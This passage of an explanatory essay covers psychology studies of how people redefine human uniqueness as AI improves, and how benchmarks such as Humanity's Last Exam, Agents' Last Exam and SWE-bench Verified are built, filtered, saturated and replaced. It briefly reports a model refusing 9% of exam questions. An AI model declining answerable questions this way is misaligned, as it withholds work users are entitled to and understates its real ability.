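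*Our tools redefine what it means to be us* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found nearly the reverse in three experiments on *agency*, the capacity to think and act, with 920 Chinese participants. In the first, 80 people read that robots such as ChatGPT had reached a remarkable level of agency, 80 read that robots such as the Roomba vacuum cleaner still had very little, and 80 read nothing. All then rated seven abilities, including planning, communication and thought, on a scale from 1 (more essential for robots) to 7 (more essential for humans). The average was 4.65 for those who had read about capable robots, 5.01 for those who had read nothing and 5.20 for those who had read about weak ones. The gap between the first two groups was moderate, at a little under half a standard deviation (Cohen's d = 0.46).

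In the second experiment, with 350 people, the researchers also asked about *experience*, the capacity to feel. Reading about capable robots again lowered the ratings for agency, which machines had gained, but did not change those for experience, which remained distinctively human. Santoro and Monin's participants instead raised their ratings of distinctively human attributes and did not change their ratings of shared ones.

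Xu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the difference. First, some of the shared attributes in the earlier work, such as computation and detecting sound, had long seemed mechanical, so their ratings may have had little room to fall. Second, both groups in the second experiment had read about robots, which may have raised everyone's ratings for experience. The second explanation is reasonable, but the first is only partly convincing because the Stanford list of shared attributes also included language, logic and communication, which are close to the abilities that the Chinese participants demoted.

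The wording of the question may matter more. Someone who learns that robots can now plan could reasonably decide that planning matters more to robots than they had thought, and move their answer towards the robot end of the scale. This would lower the score even if their view of humans had not changed. Santoro and Monin asked only about being human, which avoids this problem. Until researchers ask the same people both questions, the Chinese result is weak evidence that machines make people think less of human reasoning.

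### Since ChatGPT

Santoro and Monin's participants read about AI in the months before ChatGPT made language models familiar. In a summary for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology, the researchers asked whether people who routinely use such tools would still feel threatened or get used to them. Monin told Simmons in 2023 that the effect was probably growing.

Later studies bear on this only indirectly. Pan, Xu and Ward surveyed 487 adolescents in late 2024 for *Exploring Associations Among AI Usage, Anthropomorphism, and Perceived Human Uniqueness in Adolescents*. On scales from 0 to 10, they rated humans an average of 8.4 for planning and acting on purpose and AI 4.6. For the capacity to feel, the averages were 8.7 and 2.7. Heavier users of AI saw smaller gaps because they rated AI higher, while their ratings of humans were no different. Each extra point on a five-point scale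 of AI use went with a gap about 0.6 points smaller for planning and 0.8 points smaller for feeling. A single survey can't show whether using AI changed their views or whether people who already saw more in AI used it more. The measure of use also included things like unlocking a phone with one's face.

In a pilot study for *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett (2026) told some of 331 British participants that experts expected AI to become more intelligent than any human, and told the others that experts thought it would not do so in the near future. The first group expected AI to be more moral than the second group did (3.2 against 2.6 out of 7), though both groups rated it below the average person. A second pilot, about a fictional AI system that had made a breakthrough in vaccine research, found the same pattern.

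People were more willing to grant morality to a more intelligent machine, even though morality is one of the ten attributes that Santoro and Monin's participants had thought distinctively human. They should have been less willing if they mainly wanted to keep such attributes for themselves. This doesn't contradict the Stanford result, since a person can think that AI has a little morality and also that morality is central to being human. But it does mean that people who hear of an advance don't simply choose another human attribute and deny that machines have it.

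### Art with an AI label

In experiments on art, participants judge a piece of work as well as a list of traits, which is closer to how people dismiss a particular achievement. *Defending humankind* (Millet, Buehler and colleagues, 2023) reports four such experiments with 1,708 participants. People liked an artwork less when they were told it was made by AI than others did when told the same work was made by a human. They also thought it was less creative and so felt less awe. The difference was larger among people who believed that only humans can be creative.

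Alwin de Rooij found the same bias after pooling nearly 200 effect sizes, according to PsyPost's *AI art fails to trigger the same empathy as human works*. Knowing that an image was AI-made worsened people's response to it and even affected how they saw basic features such as colour and brightness.

Since the artwork is identical in both conditions, its quality can't explain the difference. But a lower rating isn't always a mistake, because people may value a painting partly for the effort or experience behind it, just as they value an original above a perfect copy. Someone who has always cared about this is applying an old standard when they mark down the work labelled as AI. The charge of inconsistency is stronger when people are asked only whether the work is creative, and stronger still if they had said beforehand that they would judge by the work alone. The bias also appears whether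 or not AI has just improved, so these experiments show prejudice against machine work at one moment rather than the change in standards over time that moving the goalposts involves.

People also infer who made a work from the work itself. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) concerns people who love a piece of AI-generated art and assume a human made it. They can keep believing that machines cannot make moving art, and they don't have to change their criteria to do so, because they don't realize that a machine has met them.

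### When humanlike machines make people seem less human

People may raise their idea of humanity to keep ahead of machines, but they can also lower it. In *AI-induced dehumanization*, Kim and McGill (2024) call the lowering *assimilation-induced dehumanization*. *Assimilation* here means judging two things as more alike after thinking about them together. People usually credit a humanlike machine with some mind, but less than a person has. If they then put the machine and people in roughly the same category, they see more mind in the machine and less in people.

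In one study, Kim and McGill had 280 people read either that AI could understand and respond to emotions with great skill or that it was still bad at this. The participants then placed AI, and a person such as a random stranger, on a scale from 0 (an object with no intelligence) to 100 (a mature human being). Those who had read about emotionally skilled AI placed AI higher than the other group did (41 against 27) and the person lower (78 against 83). After reading about harsh conditions in Amazon's warehouses, they were also more likely than the other group to choose an Amazon gift card over a Costco one (65% against 52%), which Kim and McGill took as a sign that they minded the workers' treatment less.

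Very unusual abilities reversed the effect. Kim and McGill showed 451 people a video of Atlas, a two-legged robot, either dancing or doing parkour. People generally see more mind in the dancing robot. When the robot's description was ordinary, those who saw it dance dehumanized people in general more than those who saw it do parkour (3.32 out of 7, against 2.99). When the description added that the robot could see infrared, ultraviolet and X-rays, those who saw it dance dehumanized people less (2.83 against 3.16). The likely reason is that X-ray vision makes a robot seem like a different kind of thing, so people contrast themselves with it.

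This result may not extend to a program that plays chess better than any human, because the study did not include a machine that does a human task extremely well. People play chess but do not have X-ray vision, so the program may not seem foreign in the same way. The study therefore does not establish that superhuman machines in general will make people think more highly of humanity.

Kim and McGill also had 651 people each read about an AI therapist, an AI that made medical diagnoses or a simple program for analysing surveys. Only the AI therapist made people seem less human. Dehumanization scores were nearly the same for those who read about the diagnostic AI (2.92) and the survey program (2.86). Most famous AI milestones, such as chess and Go, are more like diagnosis than therapy, so assimilation probably explains little of how people reacted to them. It may matter more for chatbots that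 talk about feelings.

### When examples become rare

A fourth line of research, which did not involve AI, suggests that standards can shift without anyone feeling threatened. In *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment* (2018), David Levari and colleagues showed people a long series of dots, with colours from purple to blue, and asked whether each one was blue. For some people, the share of blue dots gradually fell from half to 6%. These people began to call dots blue that they had earlier called purple, even when the researchers warned them that blue dots would become rarer or offered them money to be consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people began to call dots purple that they had earlier called blue.

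The same happened with more complicated judgments. As threatening faces became rarer, people began to see neutral faces as threatening. As unethical research proposals became rarer, they rejected proposals they would have accepted before.

Something similar could happen when people look for an AI system's failures. Suppose that out of 100 answers, an early system gets 20 wrong and words another 15 clumsily, and a reviewer counts only the wrong ones as failures. A later system, also giving 100 answers, gets 2 wrong and words another 15 clumsily. With so few wrong answers left, the reviewer starts to count the clumsy ones too, for a total of 17 failures. Wrong answers have fallen by 90%, but the failure count has fallen by only 15%, and the reviewer may believe they judged both systems by the same standard. The finding about common dots suggests that people may also call fewer machine feats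 impressive as such feats become common.

These are only analogies, since Levari and colleagues did not test judgments of AI. Their participants also made hundreds of judgments in one sitting, with no right answers to check against. A critic who wrote down in advance that beating the world chess champion would count could check that fixed standard later and would notice this kind of drift.

### Telling the causes apart

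At least three reasons could explain why people redefine an ability after a machine shows it. They may be defending human uniqueness, comparing with something new, or responding to what they have learned about how the machine does it. More than one reason can apply at once, and most of the experiments above were not designed to separate them.

The most direct support for the defence explanation comes from *Defending Human Identity* (Wang, 2026), a set of ten studies presented at a psychology convention in May. People who believed that AI's gains are humanity's losses felt that AI threatened human identity, and they reacted by denying its competence and refusing to identify with it. The effect was stronger when AI was superior and when the task was one that humans and AI share. Denying a machine's competence is much closer to moving the goalposts than valuing love more highly.

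Other evidence that people redefine abilities defensively is weaker than it looks. In Xu and colleagues' second experiment, a measure of threat accounted for only about a fifth of the fall in the importance of agency (0.08 of 0.42 in their mediation analysis). Their questions also asked whether the differences between humans and machines seemed to be shrinking, and someone can agree with that without feeling threatened. Millet and colleagues found a stronger bias among people who believe creativity is uniquely human, but this need not be defensive either. A person who thinks that only humans create will conclude from the label that an AI picture is not creative. One way to test for defensiveness would be to reassure people about the worth of human beings before they read about AI. If the effect comes from feeling threatened, reassurance should weaken it, but it should make no difference to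 people who are only using a new comparison or new knowledge.

Under the comparison explanation, people can redefine human abilities even if their pride isn't hurt. Playing chess once set people apart from every machine and no longer does, so someone asked what is special about people will mention something else. In *Does Artificial Intelligence Cause Artificial Confidence?*, Reich and Teeny (2025) found that people do compare themselves with AI. Participants became more confident of their own creativity when they believed that AI, rather than another person, had made the creative work they saw. Researchers could test the explanation by having people read about AI, then asking half of them what sets humans apart from machines and the other half what sets humans apart from trees. If a new comparison is the whole cause, the reading should change only the answers about machines. Drift of the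 kind that Levari and colleagues found would instead depend on how often people had recently seen success or failure, and it should be just as strong when they think the answers they see come from a human.

Rodney Brooks's remark that understood systems look like "just computation" is an example of the third explanation, that people redefine an ability because they know how the machine does it. Whether this knowledge causes people to revise a test is a separate question from whether it is a good reason to do so. Xu and colleagues' third experiment came close to testing the causal question, but it combined information about mechanisms with a claim about agency. It told one group that robots' behaviour showed agency like ours, and another that it did not because the underlying mechanisms were fundamentally different. The second group rated agency as slightly more essential to humans, which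 could be because they felt less threatened, because they had learned about the mechanism, or because they had read that robots lack real agency.

A study of Chinese linguistics students by Zhang et al. gives some reason to doubt that technical knowledge matters much. A course in computational linguistics did not change how the students valued either the distinctive attributes or the shared ones. But the students were again judging human attributes, not whether a task they now knew how to program still took intelligence, which is the judgment the explanation is about.

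A better test would keep the machine's performance the same and vary only the explanation. All participants would watch a program solve the same problems, half would learn how it worked, and all would say how much intelligence the problems require. If only those who learned the method lowered their answers, knowing the method would be the cause. If both groups lowered them equally, the program's success alone would be enough to explain the change. The researchers could then explain to a third group how a human expert solves the same problems. McDermott's argument about brute force implies that people who discount the program because they know how it works should discount the expert as well. If they discounted only the program, they would be applying a double standard, and a wish to protect human uniqueness would be the more likely cause.

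## How new benchmarks are built from what current models get wrong

When the best AI systems answer nearly every question on a benchmark, their scores are too close to tell them apart (a state known as *saturation*), so researchers deliberately build a harder one. One way to make sure it is hard is *adversarial filtering*, in which the builders give candidate questions to a few chosen models and keep only the ones that those models get wrong. Low scores on the finished test are then partly a result of this selection, which limits what anyone can conclude from them or from the rise that usually follows.

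### Humanity's Last Exam

The best-known test of this kind is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions in more than a hundred subjects. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, and the data company Scale AI built it because leading models had passed 90% on MMLU, an older test of academic knowledge. One question asks how many paired tendons a small bone in a hummingbird's tail supports. As *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026), their paper in Nature, explains, a question had to get through several steps:

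1. An expert wrote a question with one short, checkable answer that a quick web search would not find, and supplied a full solution. The best 50 questions earned $5,000 each and the next 500 earned $500 each.
2. Leading models tried it. These were GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, with two more OpenAI models for questions without images. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong. On a multiple-choice question, one model was allowed to be right, since it might have guessed.
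3. Reviewers with graduate degrees helped the expert improve the question, and the organisers or trained experts decided whether to accept it.

Contributors made more than 70,000 attempts to stump the models, and only about 13,000 succeeded. Reviewers reduced those to about 6,000 candidates, which supplied the 2,500 public questions and a private set. The builders withhold the private set to check whether developers have tuned their models to the public one.

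On the finished exam, without tools, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. The later GPT-5 scored 25.3%. In June 2026, R&D World (2026) listed scores without tools of 41.4% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 59.0% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5. By September, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 60.9% without tools and 65.0% with them, according to Anthropic figures republished by the software company Vellum.

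In an earlier Anthropic run, described in notes titled *Humanity's Last Exam*, "with tools" meant that the model could search the web, open pages and run code. The testers blocked sites known to discuss the exam, and a second model checked the transcripts for copied answers. Tools added 10.8 points to GPT-5.5's score and 4.1 to Fable 5.1's. Comparing Fable 5.1's 65.0% with tools to the launch scores therefore counts access to a search engine as an improvement in the model. Without tools, the best score has risen from about 8% at launch to about 61%.

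An independent run roughly matches Anthropic's figures. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 scored 53% even though it refused to answer 9% of the questions. If the testers counted refusals as failures, the model got about 58% of the questions it answered right (53 ÷ 91). Anthropic's figure for the model without tools was 57.8%.

### Why some failures disappear on a second try

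A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can fail a question on one run and answer it correctly on the next. Builders who test each question once and keep the ones the model fails will therefore keep some that it can usually answer.

Suppose a model has a 90% chance of correctly answering each of 500 easy questions and a 30% chance of correctly answering each of 500 hard ones, so it averages 60% across all 1,000. The benchmark's builders run it once and keep only the questions it fails, which on average leaves 50 easy questions and 350 hard ones. The model's score on those 400 questions in that run is 0% by construction. If the builders test the unchanged model on them again, it should correctly answer 45 of the easy questions and 105 of the hard ones, for a score of 150 out of 400, or 37.5%.

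In general, let p be the model's chance of answering a given question, and let E stand for the average over the whole pool. The expected score on the retest is

E[p(1 − p)] ÷ E[1 − p].

The denominator is the share of the pool that the model fails (0.40 in the example), and the numerator is the share that it first fails and then answers correctly (0.15).

This is *regression to the mean*, the tendency of results selected for being extreme to be less extreme when measured again. The effect is larger when luck played a larger part in the first result. If the model had a 60% chance on every question, its failures would be entirely bad luck, and it would score 60% on the retest. If it always answered some questions correctly and never answered the others correctly, it would still score 0%. If only questions the model had failed twice were kept, about 5 easy and 245 hard questions would remain,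 and the model would score 31.2% on them. More rounds of filtering would bring the score closer to 30% but no lower, because the model has a 30% chance on even the hard questions.

So part of the early rise on a filtered test can happen without the models improving, particularly if people treat the filtering run as the starting score. "Humanity's Last Exam" instead reports scores from a new run of the models on the finished exam. It attributes the scores above zero to this kind of noise and warns that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress.

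In their retest, the four models that had served as filters scored between 2.7% and 8.0%, and some of that came from multiple-choice questions that one of them had been allowed to get right. Regression to the mean therefore explains at most about 8 points, and cannot explain scores of 60%. Better models are the obvious explanation for most of the rise. Some of it may come from the public questions, which developers of later models could see.

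### What the filter does to rankings and answers

Filtering also puts the models used to do it at a disadvantage. Suppose a rival model also averages 60% on the pool of 1,000 questions, but the questions it finds easy are unrelated to the ones the first model finds easy. On the 400 filtered questions, the rival should score 60% and the first model 37.5%, even though they do equally well on the full pool.

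Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found this bias in real tests. They used each of 18 language models to filter four existing tests of language understanding and common sense, then compared all 18 on each filtered version. On one test, of whether one sentence follows from another, most models scored 80% to 90% before filtering, but none scored above 45% after the strongest model had filtered it. The model used as the filter usually fell several places in the ranking and never rose. The order of the other models also changed depending on which model did the filtering. Some of that was probably noise, since the filtered scores were so close that a few answers could change a model's rank.

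Those models are tiny by today's standards; the largest has 1.5 billion parameters. Phang and colleagues suggested that filtering with several different models at once might reduce the unfairness, and HLE was filtered this way. Its launch results allow a rough check for remaining unfairness. DeepSeek R1, which was not used as a filter, scored 8.5% on the questions without images, while o1, which was, scored 8.0% on the whole exam. If filtering had put o1 at a large disadvantage, R1 should have scored much higher, assuming the two models have similar ability. But the scores cover different questions, so this is weak evidence.

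Bowman and Dahl (2021), in *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, argued that finding questions which current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for making a useful benchmark. Filtering removes whatever the model used for filtering already does well, even if it is essential to the task. A driving test made up only of manoeuvres that last year's learners failed might leave out braking, and a new learner who couldn't brake would lose no marks. Developers can also do well on such a test by building a model that makes different mistakes rather than fewer. Any imperfect model would score zero on a test made up only of its own mistakes, so we can learn little from that score about how good the model is.

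Filtering also raises the share of faulty questions. If the official answer is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question stays in. Suppose that 3% of submitted questions have a wrong official answer and that the models answer 80% of the sound ones. Out of 100 submissions, 3 faulty questions and about 19 sound ones survive, so about 13% of the surviving questions are faulty. If the models could answer 95% of the sound ones, the faulty share would be 38%. Builders therefore depend more on people to check the answers as models improve.

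Phang and colleagues found signs of this too. Five people had labelled each question in two of their tests, and the labellers agreed least on the questions that survived filtering by strong models. Five years later, HLE has a similar problem. After two rounds of checks and corrections, its builders estimated that experts would dispute 15.4% of the public answers. For a set of biology, chemistry and health questions, the figure was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count an answer as disputed. An expert who disputes an answer may be mistaken, but some official answers are probably wrong, and a perfect model would lose marks on those. A score of 61% may therefore be closer to the highest achievable score than it looks.

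### Room at the top

Benchmark builders still have a good reason to look for hard questions. A question that every model answers correctly adds the same amount to every score, so it doesn't help show which model is better. Builders can leave such a question out without denying that answering it takes ability.

Bowman and Dahl accepted this part of the argument and asked for benchmarks that are much harder, much larger or both. Going from 80% to 81% removes one error in twenty, as does going from 98% to 98.1%, but they say that detecting the second improvement takes two orders of magnitude more questions. The usual formula for comparing two independent scores gives a smaller factor. The number of questions needed is proportional to p(1 − p) ÷ d², where p is the score and d is the difference to be detected. That gives 0.16 ÷ 0.01² = 1,600 at 80% and 0.0196 ÷ 0.001² = 19,600 at 98%, or about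 twelve times as many. Even that increase would be expensive when experts have to write each question.

A test can also be too hard. When HLE came out, the margins of error for GPT-4o (2.7% ± 0.6) and Claude 3.5 Sonnet (4.1% ± 0.8) met at 3.3%, so the exam barely separated two of the models used to filter its questions. It became more useful once better models were scoring 25% or 40%. The testing firm Artificial Analysis now lists HLE among its "legacy evaluations" and uses a test called HLE-Diamond in its main index (*Intelligence Benchmarking*). Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the top score on HLE-Diamond in October, according to the firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

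HLE's builders never offered a high score as proof of intelligence, so replacing the benchmark in an index does not move their goalposts. They wrote in the Nature paper that a high score would show expert-level performance on questions with definite answers, but would not by itself suggest AGI or the ability to do research independently. The name "Humanity's Last Exam" suggests more, and readers who relied on it could reasonably feel that someone had changed the terms.

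### Humanity's First Exam

In November 2026, researchers at Google published *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026), a set of 544 prompts that test things people find easy. One prompt asks how many coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The researchers also selected prompts that models got wrong, though much less strictly than the builders of HLE did.

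The researchers started from mistakes by leading models that people had shared on social media, identified the skills involved, and wrote new questions for each skill. A question qualified if at least one of five models got it wrong at least once in four tries. It also had to be easy to explain, solvable without expert knowledge, and have "shock value", meaning that failure would look absurd in such an advanced system. They then wrote four variants of each question, changing details such as names or layout but keeping the logic. At least one of seven models had to fail each variant.

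This produced 315 families of five prompts. Four people tried the original question in each family, and the researchers dropped the 64 families in which fewer than three solved it. They removed another 115 after checking for ambiguity, wrong answers and faulty variants. Finally, they cut one variant from each of the remaining 136 families, leaving four prompts in each.

A question qualified for this exam if models got it wrong just once in 20 tries, whereas an exact-answer question qualified for HLE only if every model got it wrong. If each of the five models had an independent 95% chance of answering a question correctly on each try, the question would still qualify about 64% of the time (1 − 0.95²⁰), so high scores were to be expected. On a single try, without tools, the best five of 18 models got 96% to 98% right. Those scores probably still understate how well the models do on easy questions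 in general, because the researchers chose questions that models had gotten wrong at least once.

Sixteen of the 18 models came out after the researchers had finished collecting prompts, so most were not tested on their own failures. Some unfairness could remain if new models inherit their predecessors' mistakes. The panel of seven had three models from Google, three from Anthropic and only one from OpenAI, which might favour OpenAI's newer models. Those models took first, second and fourth place, though they may just be better.

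When the researchers required consistency, the best five models averaged 86%. The measure, called *family pass^4*, works as follows. The researchers ran each model six times on each prompt and counted the correct answers, c. They then calculated the chance that four of those six runs, picked at random without repeats, would all be correct:

C(c, 4) ÷ C(6, 4),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k things from n. This equals 1 if all six answers are right, 1/3 if five are, 1/15 if four are, and 0 otherwise. They multiplied the results for the four prompts in a family, which gives the chance of 16 correct answers, four to each prompt. The final score is the average over the 136 families.

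The consistency score is strict. A model that gets 23 of the 24 answers in a family right has a single-try accuracy of 96% on that family, but a consistency score of 1/3.

Two systems can be equally accurate but differ in consistency. Suppose each averages 97.5% on 40 questions. The first always answers the same 39 correctly and fails the other one, while the second has a 97.5% chance of answering each question correctly. If both try every question four times, the first gets all four tries right on 97.5% of the questions, but the second does so on 90.4% on average (0.975⁴). People who rely on the first system can learn where it fails and work around it, while the second may fail on any question.

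But family pass^4 does not measure this property alone, because a model also loses marks for prompts it gets wrong every time. Kelly and colleagues found that such prompts caused about half of the shortfall on average. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, scored 92.4% on the family measure, and a few such prompts seem to have caused nearly all of its shortfall. On individual prompts, it scored 97.8% on one try and 97.5% when all four tries had to be right, so its answers hardly varied from run to run. Across all the models, about 73% of wrong answers were errors in visual perception.

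Kelly and colleagues did not move a goalpost by reporting this measure, because they published both kinds of score together and built on a consistency measure that other researchers had proposed in 2024. A critic would be moving one if they had said that 95% on easy questions would impress them, then demanded 16 correct answers in a row after seeing these results.

Such a critic should also ask how people would do. On the 136 original questions that stayed in the exam, individual people were right 90.8% of the time, which is below the single-try scores of the top 12 models on the full exam. The human figure is probably too high, again because of regression to the mean. The researchers had used the same human answers to throw out questions that people found hard, so a new group of people would probably do slightly worse.

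The volunteers did not answer the same questions repeatedly, so there is no human score for consistency. Someone with an independent 90.8% chance of getting each of 16 answers right would get them all right about 21% of the time. People would probably do better than that, because real mistakes cluster on particular questions, but nobody has shown that they would reach 86%. The results support the claim that leading models sometimes fail at simple things, but not the claim that models fail more often than people do.

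### Agents' Last Exam

*Agents' Last Exam*, released in June 2026, tests whether AI agents can do professional work on a computer. Sun, Han and colleagues (2026) asked specialists to contribute projects that had taken them days or weeks, and turned these into 1,490 tasks in 55 fields. The tasks include laying out a circuit board and computing legal fees from a billing register. Each task had to match real practice, take an expert substantial time, and produce something that could be checked against a clear standard, usually by a program.

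Tasks could be included even if a model passed them. However, Sun and colleagues describe their difficulty levels partly by how current agents performed. The hardest level has 38 tasks, and most agents passed none of them. An average pass rate below 1% at that level is therefore less striking than it sounds. If the researchers sorted the tasks using the same runs that they reported, agents would also pass some of the tasks they had failed on a second try.

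The launch scores and the later ones do not cover the same set of tasks. Sun and colleagues tested agents on 152 public tasks. Snorkel AI, which helps fund the benchmark, has an archived leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam*, that covers 147 tasks. Its current leaderboard, *Agents' Last Exam v1.1*, covers 122.

| Version | Public tasks | System | Fully completed | Average with partial credit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
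| Launch, June 2026 | 152 | GPT-5.5 | 24.0% | – |
| Archived leaderboard | 147 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 38.2% | 63.2% |
| Archived leaderboard | 147 | GPT-6 Astra | 34.2% | 59.3% |
| Version 1.1 | 122 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 45.9% | 77.4% |
| Version 1.1 | 122 | Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 71.6% |
| Version 1.1 | 122 | GPT-6 Astra | 42.6% | 73.1% |

The two ways of scoring are easy to mix up. GPT-6 Astra fully completed 34.2% of tasks, about 10 points more than the 24.0% at launch, though on a slightly different set of tasks. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) quotes 59.3% for the model without saying that this includes partial credit, which makes the gain look like 35 points.

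Changing the tasks also changed the scores. GPT-6 Astra completed 34.2% of the 147 tasks and 42.6% of the 122 in version 1.1, though the leaderboards list the same model and software for both. The number of tasks it completed hardly changed, from about 50 to about 52, as would be expected if version 1.1 mainly dropped tasks that the model had failed. New tasks or a luckier run could also have produced this result. The builders may have had good reasons for dropping tasks, such as faults in them.

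The rise in the best score from 24.0% to 45.9% may therefore partly reflect the change in tasks. GPT-5.5 completed about 36.5 of the 152 launch tasks on average. If all 122 tasks in version 1.1 came from the launch set and GPT-5.5 had failed all 30 of the others, it would have scored about 30% on the 122, and the gain would be 16 points instead of 22. This estimate does not hold if version 1.1 includes new tasks, which it may, since the builders plan to replace public tasks about every six months. None of the models tested at launch appears on the version 1.1 leaderboard. Running GPT-5.5 on the 122 tasks would show how much of the difference comes from better models.

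## How changing tests distort the apparent speed of progress

Changes to benchmarks other than Agents' Last Exam also make progress hard to judge. Many benchmarks become too easy for leading models within a few years and researchers switch to harder ones, so anyone measuring how fast AI is improving has to compare scores from different tests.

### Measuring saturation

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) examined 60 text-based benchmarks, drawn mainly from major AI developers' reports. They call a benchmark saturated when its leading models score too close together to tell apart reliably and the best score is near the highest anyone can expect. They measure how close the models are with an index based on the best score, s₁, and the fifth-best, s₅.

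Any score on a limited number of questions is partly luck. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance error, is

SE(s) = √(s(1 − s) ÷ m).

Normally m would be the number of questions, but Akhtar and colleagues by default use the square root of that number so that the size of a test does not dominate the result. The standard error of the gap between the first and fifth models' scores is √(SE(s₁)² + SE(s₅)²). Dividing the gap by its standard error gives R, and the index is exp(−R²), which equals 1 when the two models tie and falls towards 0 as the gap grows.

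Suppose the best model scores 92% and the fifth-best 89% on a test of 900 questions. Then m is 30, and the standard error of the gap is √((0.0736 + 0.0979) ÷ 30), or about 0.076. R is therefore 0.03 ÷ 0.076, or about 0.40. This gives an index of about 0.85, which Akhtar and colleagues class as high saturation.

That result depends heavily on the default setting. If all 900 questions count in full, the standard error shrinks to 0.014, R rises to 2.2 and the index falls to about 0.01. The usual statistical standard requires a gap of at least 1.96 standard errors, so this test does separate the two models. Some benchmarks that the study classes as highly saturated may therefore still be able to rank the best models.

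The index also doesn't account for how high the scores are. Scores of 5% and 3% on the same 900 questions also give 0.85, although both models fail almost every question. Akhtar and colleagues acknowledge this, and call a benchmark *stagnated* if its leading models are close together but far from the top. A stagnated benchmark can become useful again when models improve, as Humanity's Last Exam did.

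Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or more on the index, and 14 of those scored 0.9 or more. The share scoring at least 0.7 was 42.9% among benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5% among those more than five years old. This trend with age was not statistically significant, so the evidence that rates increase with age is weaker than the paper's abstract suggests.

Hiding the test questions gave no measurable protection. Only eight of the benchmarks had hidden test sets, too few to rule out a moderate benefit. But the finding makes sense, because a model can get better at a subject even when developers can't train it on the test questions.

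Larger tests had lower index values, and Akhtar and colleagues recommend them partly for that reason. Some of this difference follows from the formula, because more questions mean a smaller standard error. For example, scores of 92% and 89% on 10,000 questions would give an index of 0.59 instead of 0.85.

### Steady progress on a changing test

A test cannot register much further improvement once models get nearly everything right, which is called a *ceiling effect*. A test can also fail to register improvement when models still get nearly everything wrong, which is called a *floor effect*. Both effects can distort a chart of progress, as a simple calculation shows.

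Let a be a system's ability and d a test's difficulty, measured on the same scale. Suppose the system's score follows a logistic curve:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − d)).

In a hypothetical example, a system scores 50% when its ability equals the test's difficulty. The test has a difficulty of 0, and the system's ability rises by one unit a year.

| Year | Ability | Score | Points gained | Share of remaining errors removed |
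|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −3 | 5% | – | – |
| 1 | −2 | 12% | 7 | 8% |
| 2 | −1 | 27% | 15 | 17% |
| 3 | 0 | 50% | 23 | 32% |
| 4 | 1 | 73% | 23 | 46% |
| 5 | 2 | 88% | 15 | 56% |
| 6 | 3 | 95% | 7 | 60% |

Judging by the scores, progress starts slowly, surges and then stalls. In year 6, researchers decide the test is saturated and replace it with one of difficulty 6, on which the same system scores 5%. On a chart of headline scores this looks like a collapse, although the system's ability has risen by the same amount every year.

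The last column of the table gives the opposite impression, because each new system removes a larger share of the remaining errors than the one before. If a company's score rises from 88% to 95%, it can truthfully announce that it has removed almost 60% of the remaining errors, while a critic can truthfully reply that the gain was only 7 points, less than a third of the gain two years earlier.

The apparent speed of progress also depends on when researchers replace their tests. Researchers who use each test from when the best system scores 5% until it scores 95% will see an average gain of 15 points a year. Those who use each test only while the best score is between 27% and 73% will see 23 points a year. The second group might conclude that AI is improving about 50% faster, even if both groups are testing the same systems.

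Real tests mix easy and hard questions, and the mix can cause stalls of its own. Suppose half of a test's questions have difficulty 0 and the other half have difficulty 6. Raising ability from −1 to 1 adds about 23 points to the total score, but raising it from 2 to 4 adds only 10, because the system already gets most of the easy questions right and still gets most of the hard ones wrong. Going from 5 to 7 adds 23 points again. Someone watching the scores might think that AI progress had stalled, when the test had too few questions of medium difficulty to show it.

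The same ambiguity affects real scores. On Humanity's Last Exam, without tools, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% when the test launched in January 2025, GPT-5 scored 25.3% that August, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 60.9% by September 2026. Scores rose by about 2.5 points a month in the first period and 2.7 in the second, so progress looks steady. Inverting the logistic formula gives ability relative to the test as ln(score ÷ (1 − score)). On that scale, the monthly gain fell from 0.19 units to 0.12, a slowdown of about 40%.

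The exam's known faults exaggerate that slowdown, because filtering lowered o1's score and wrong official answers hold down the best current scores. If no model can score above 85%, for example, the slowdown shrinks to about 32%. Even so, progress still looks steady when measured in points and markedly slower on the logistic scale.

### A test dropped for its faults

In the example above, researchers replaced a sound test because systems had become too good for it. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the main tests of AI programming, also had serious faults. It consists of 500 problems from open-source software projects. A model receives a project's code and a description of something that needs fixing, then changes the code, and automated tests check whether the change works. OpenAI released it in August 2024, after programmers had checked problems from an older set for unclear descriptions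 and unfair tests.

By early 2026 leading models were solving about 80% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified. That February, OpenAI said the benchmark had lost its value, according to *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress. Models had seen some of the problems in training, and many of the automated tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions.

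Unfair tests lower scores, while memorized solutions raise them. Suppose that 50 of the 500 problems have unfair tests, such as tests that require a function name the description never mentions. A perfect programmer who had never seen the project's own solution would score about 90%. A model that remembered the solution could use the right name and score higher. Near the top, a higher score could therefore reflect better memory, and a real gain in skill might not raise the score.

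Such faults also matter more when scores are high. A model that solves 40% of the 500 problems fails 300, so the 50 unfair ones make up at most a sixth of its failures. A model that solves 80% fails only 100, and half of those could be unfair. The tests were no worse in 2026 than in 2024, but their faults could account for much more of the difference between leading models. A stall at 80% would therefore have been weak evidence about whether AI was still getting better at programming.

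### Linking tests through shared models

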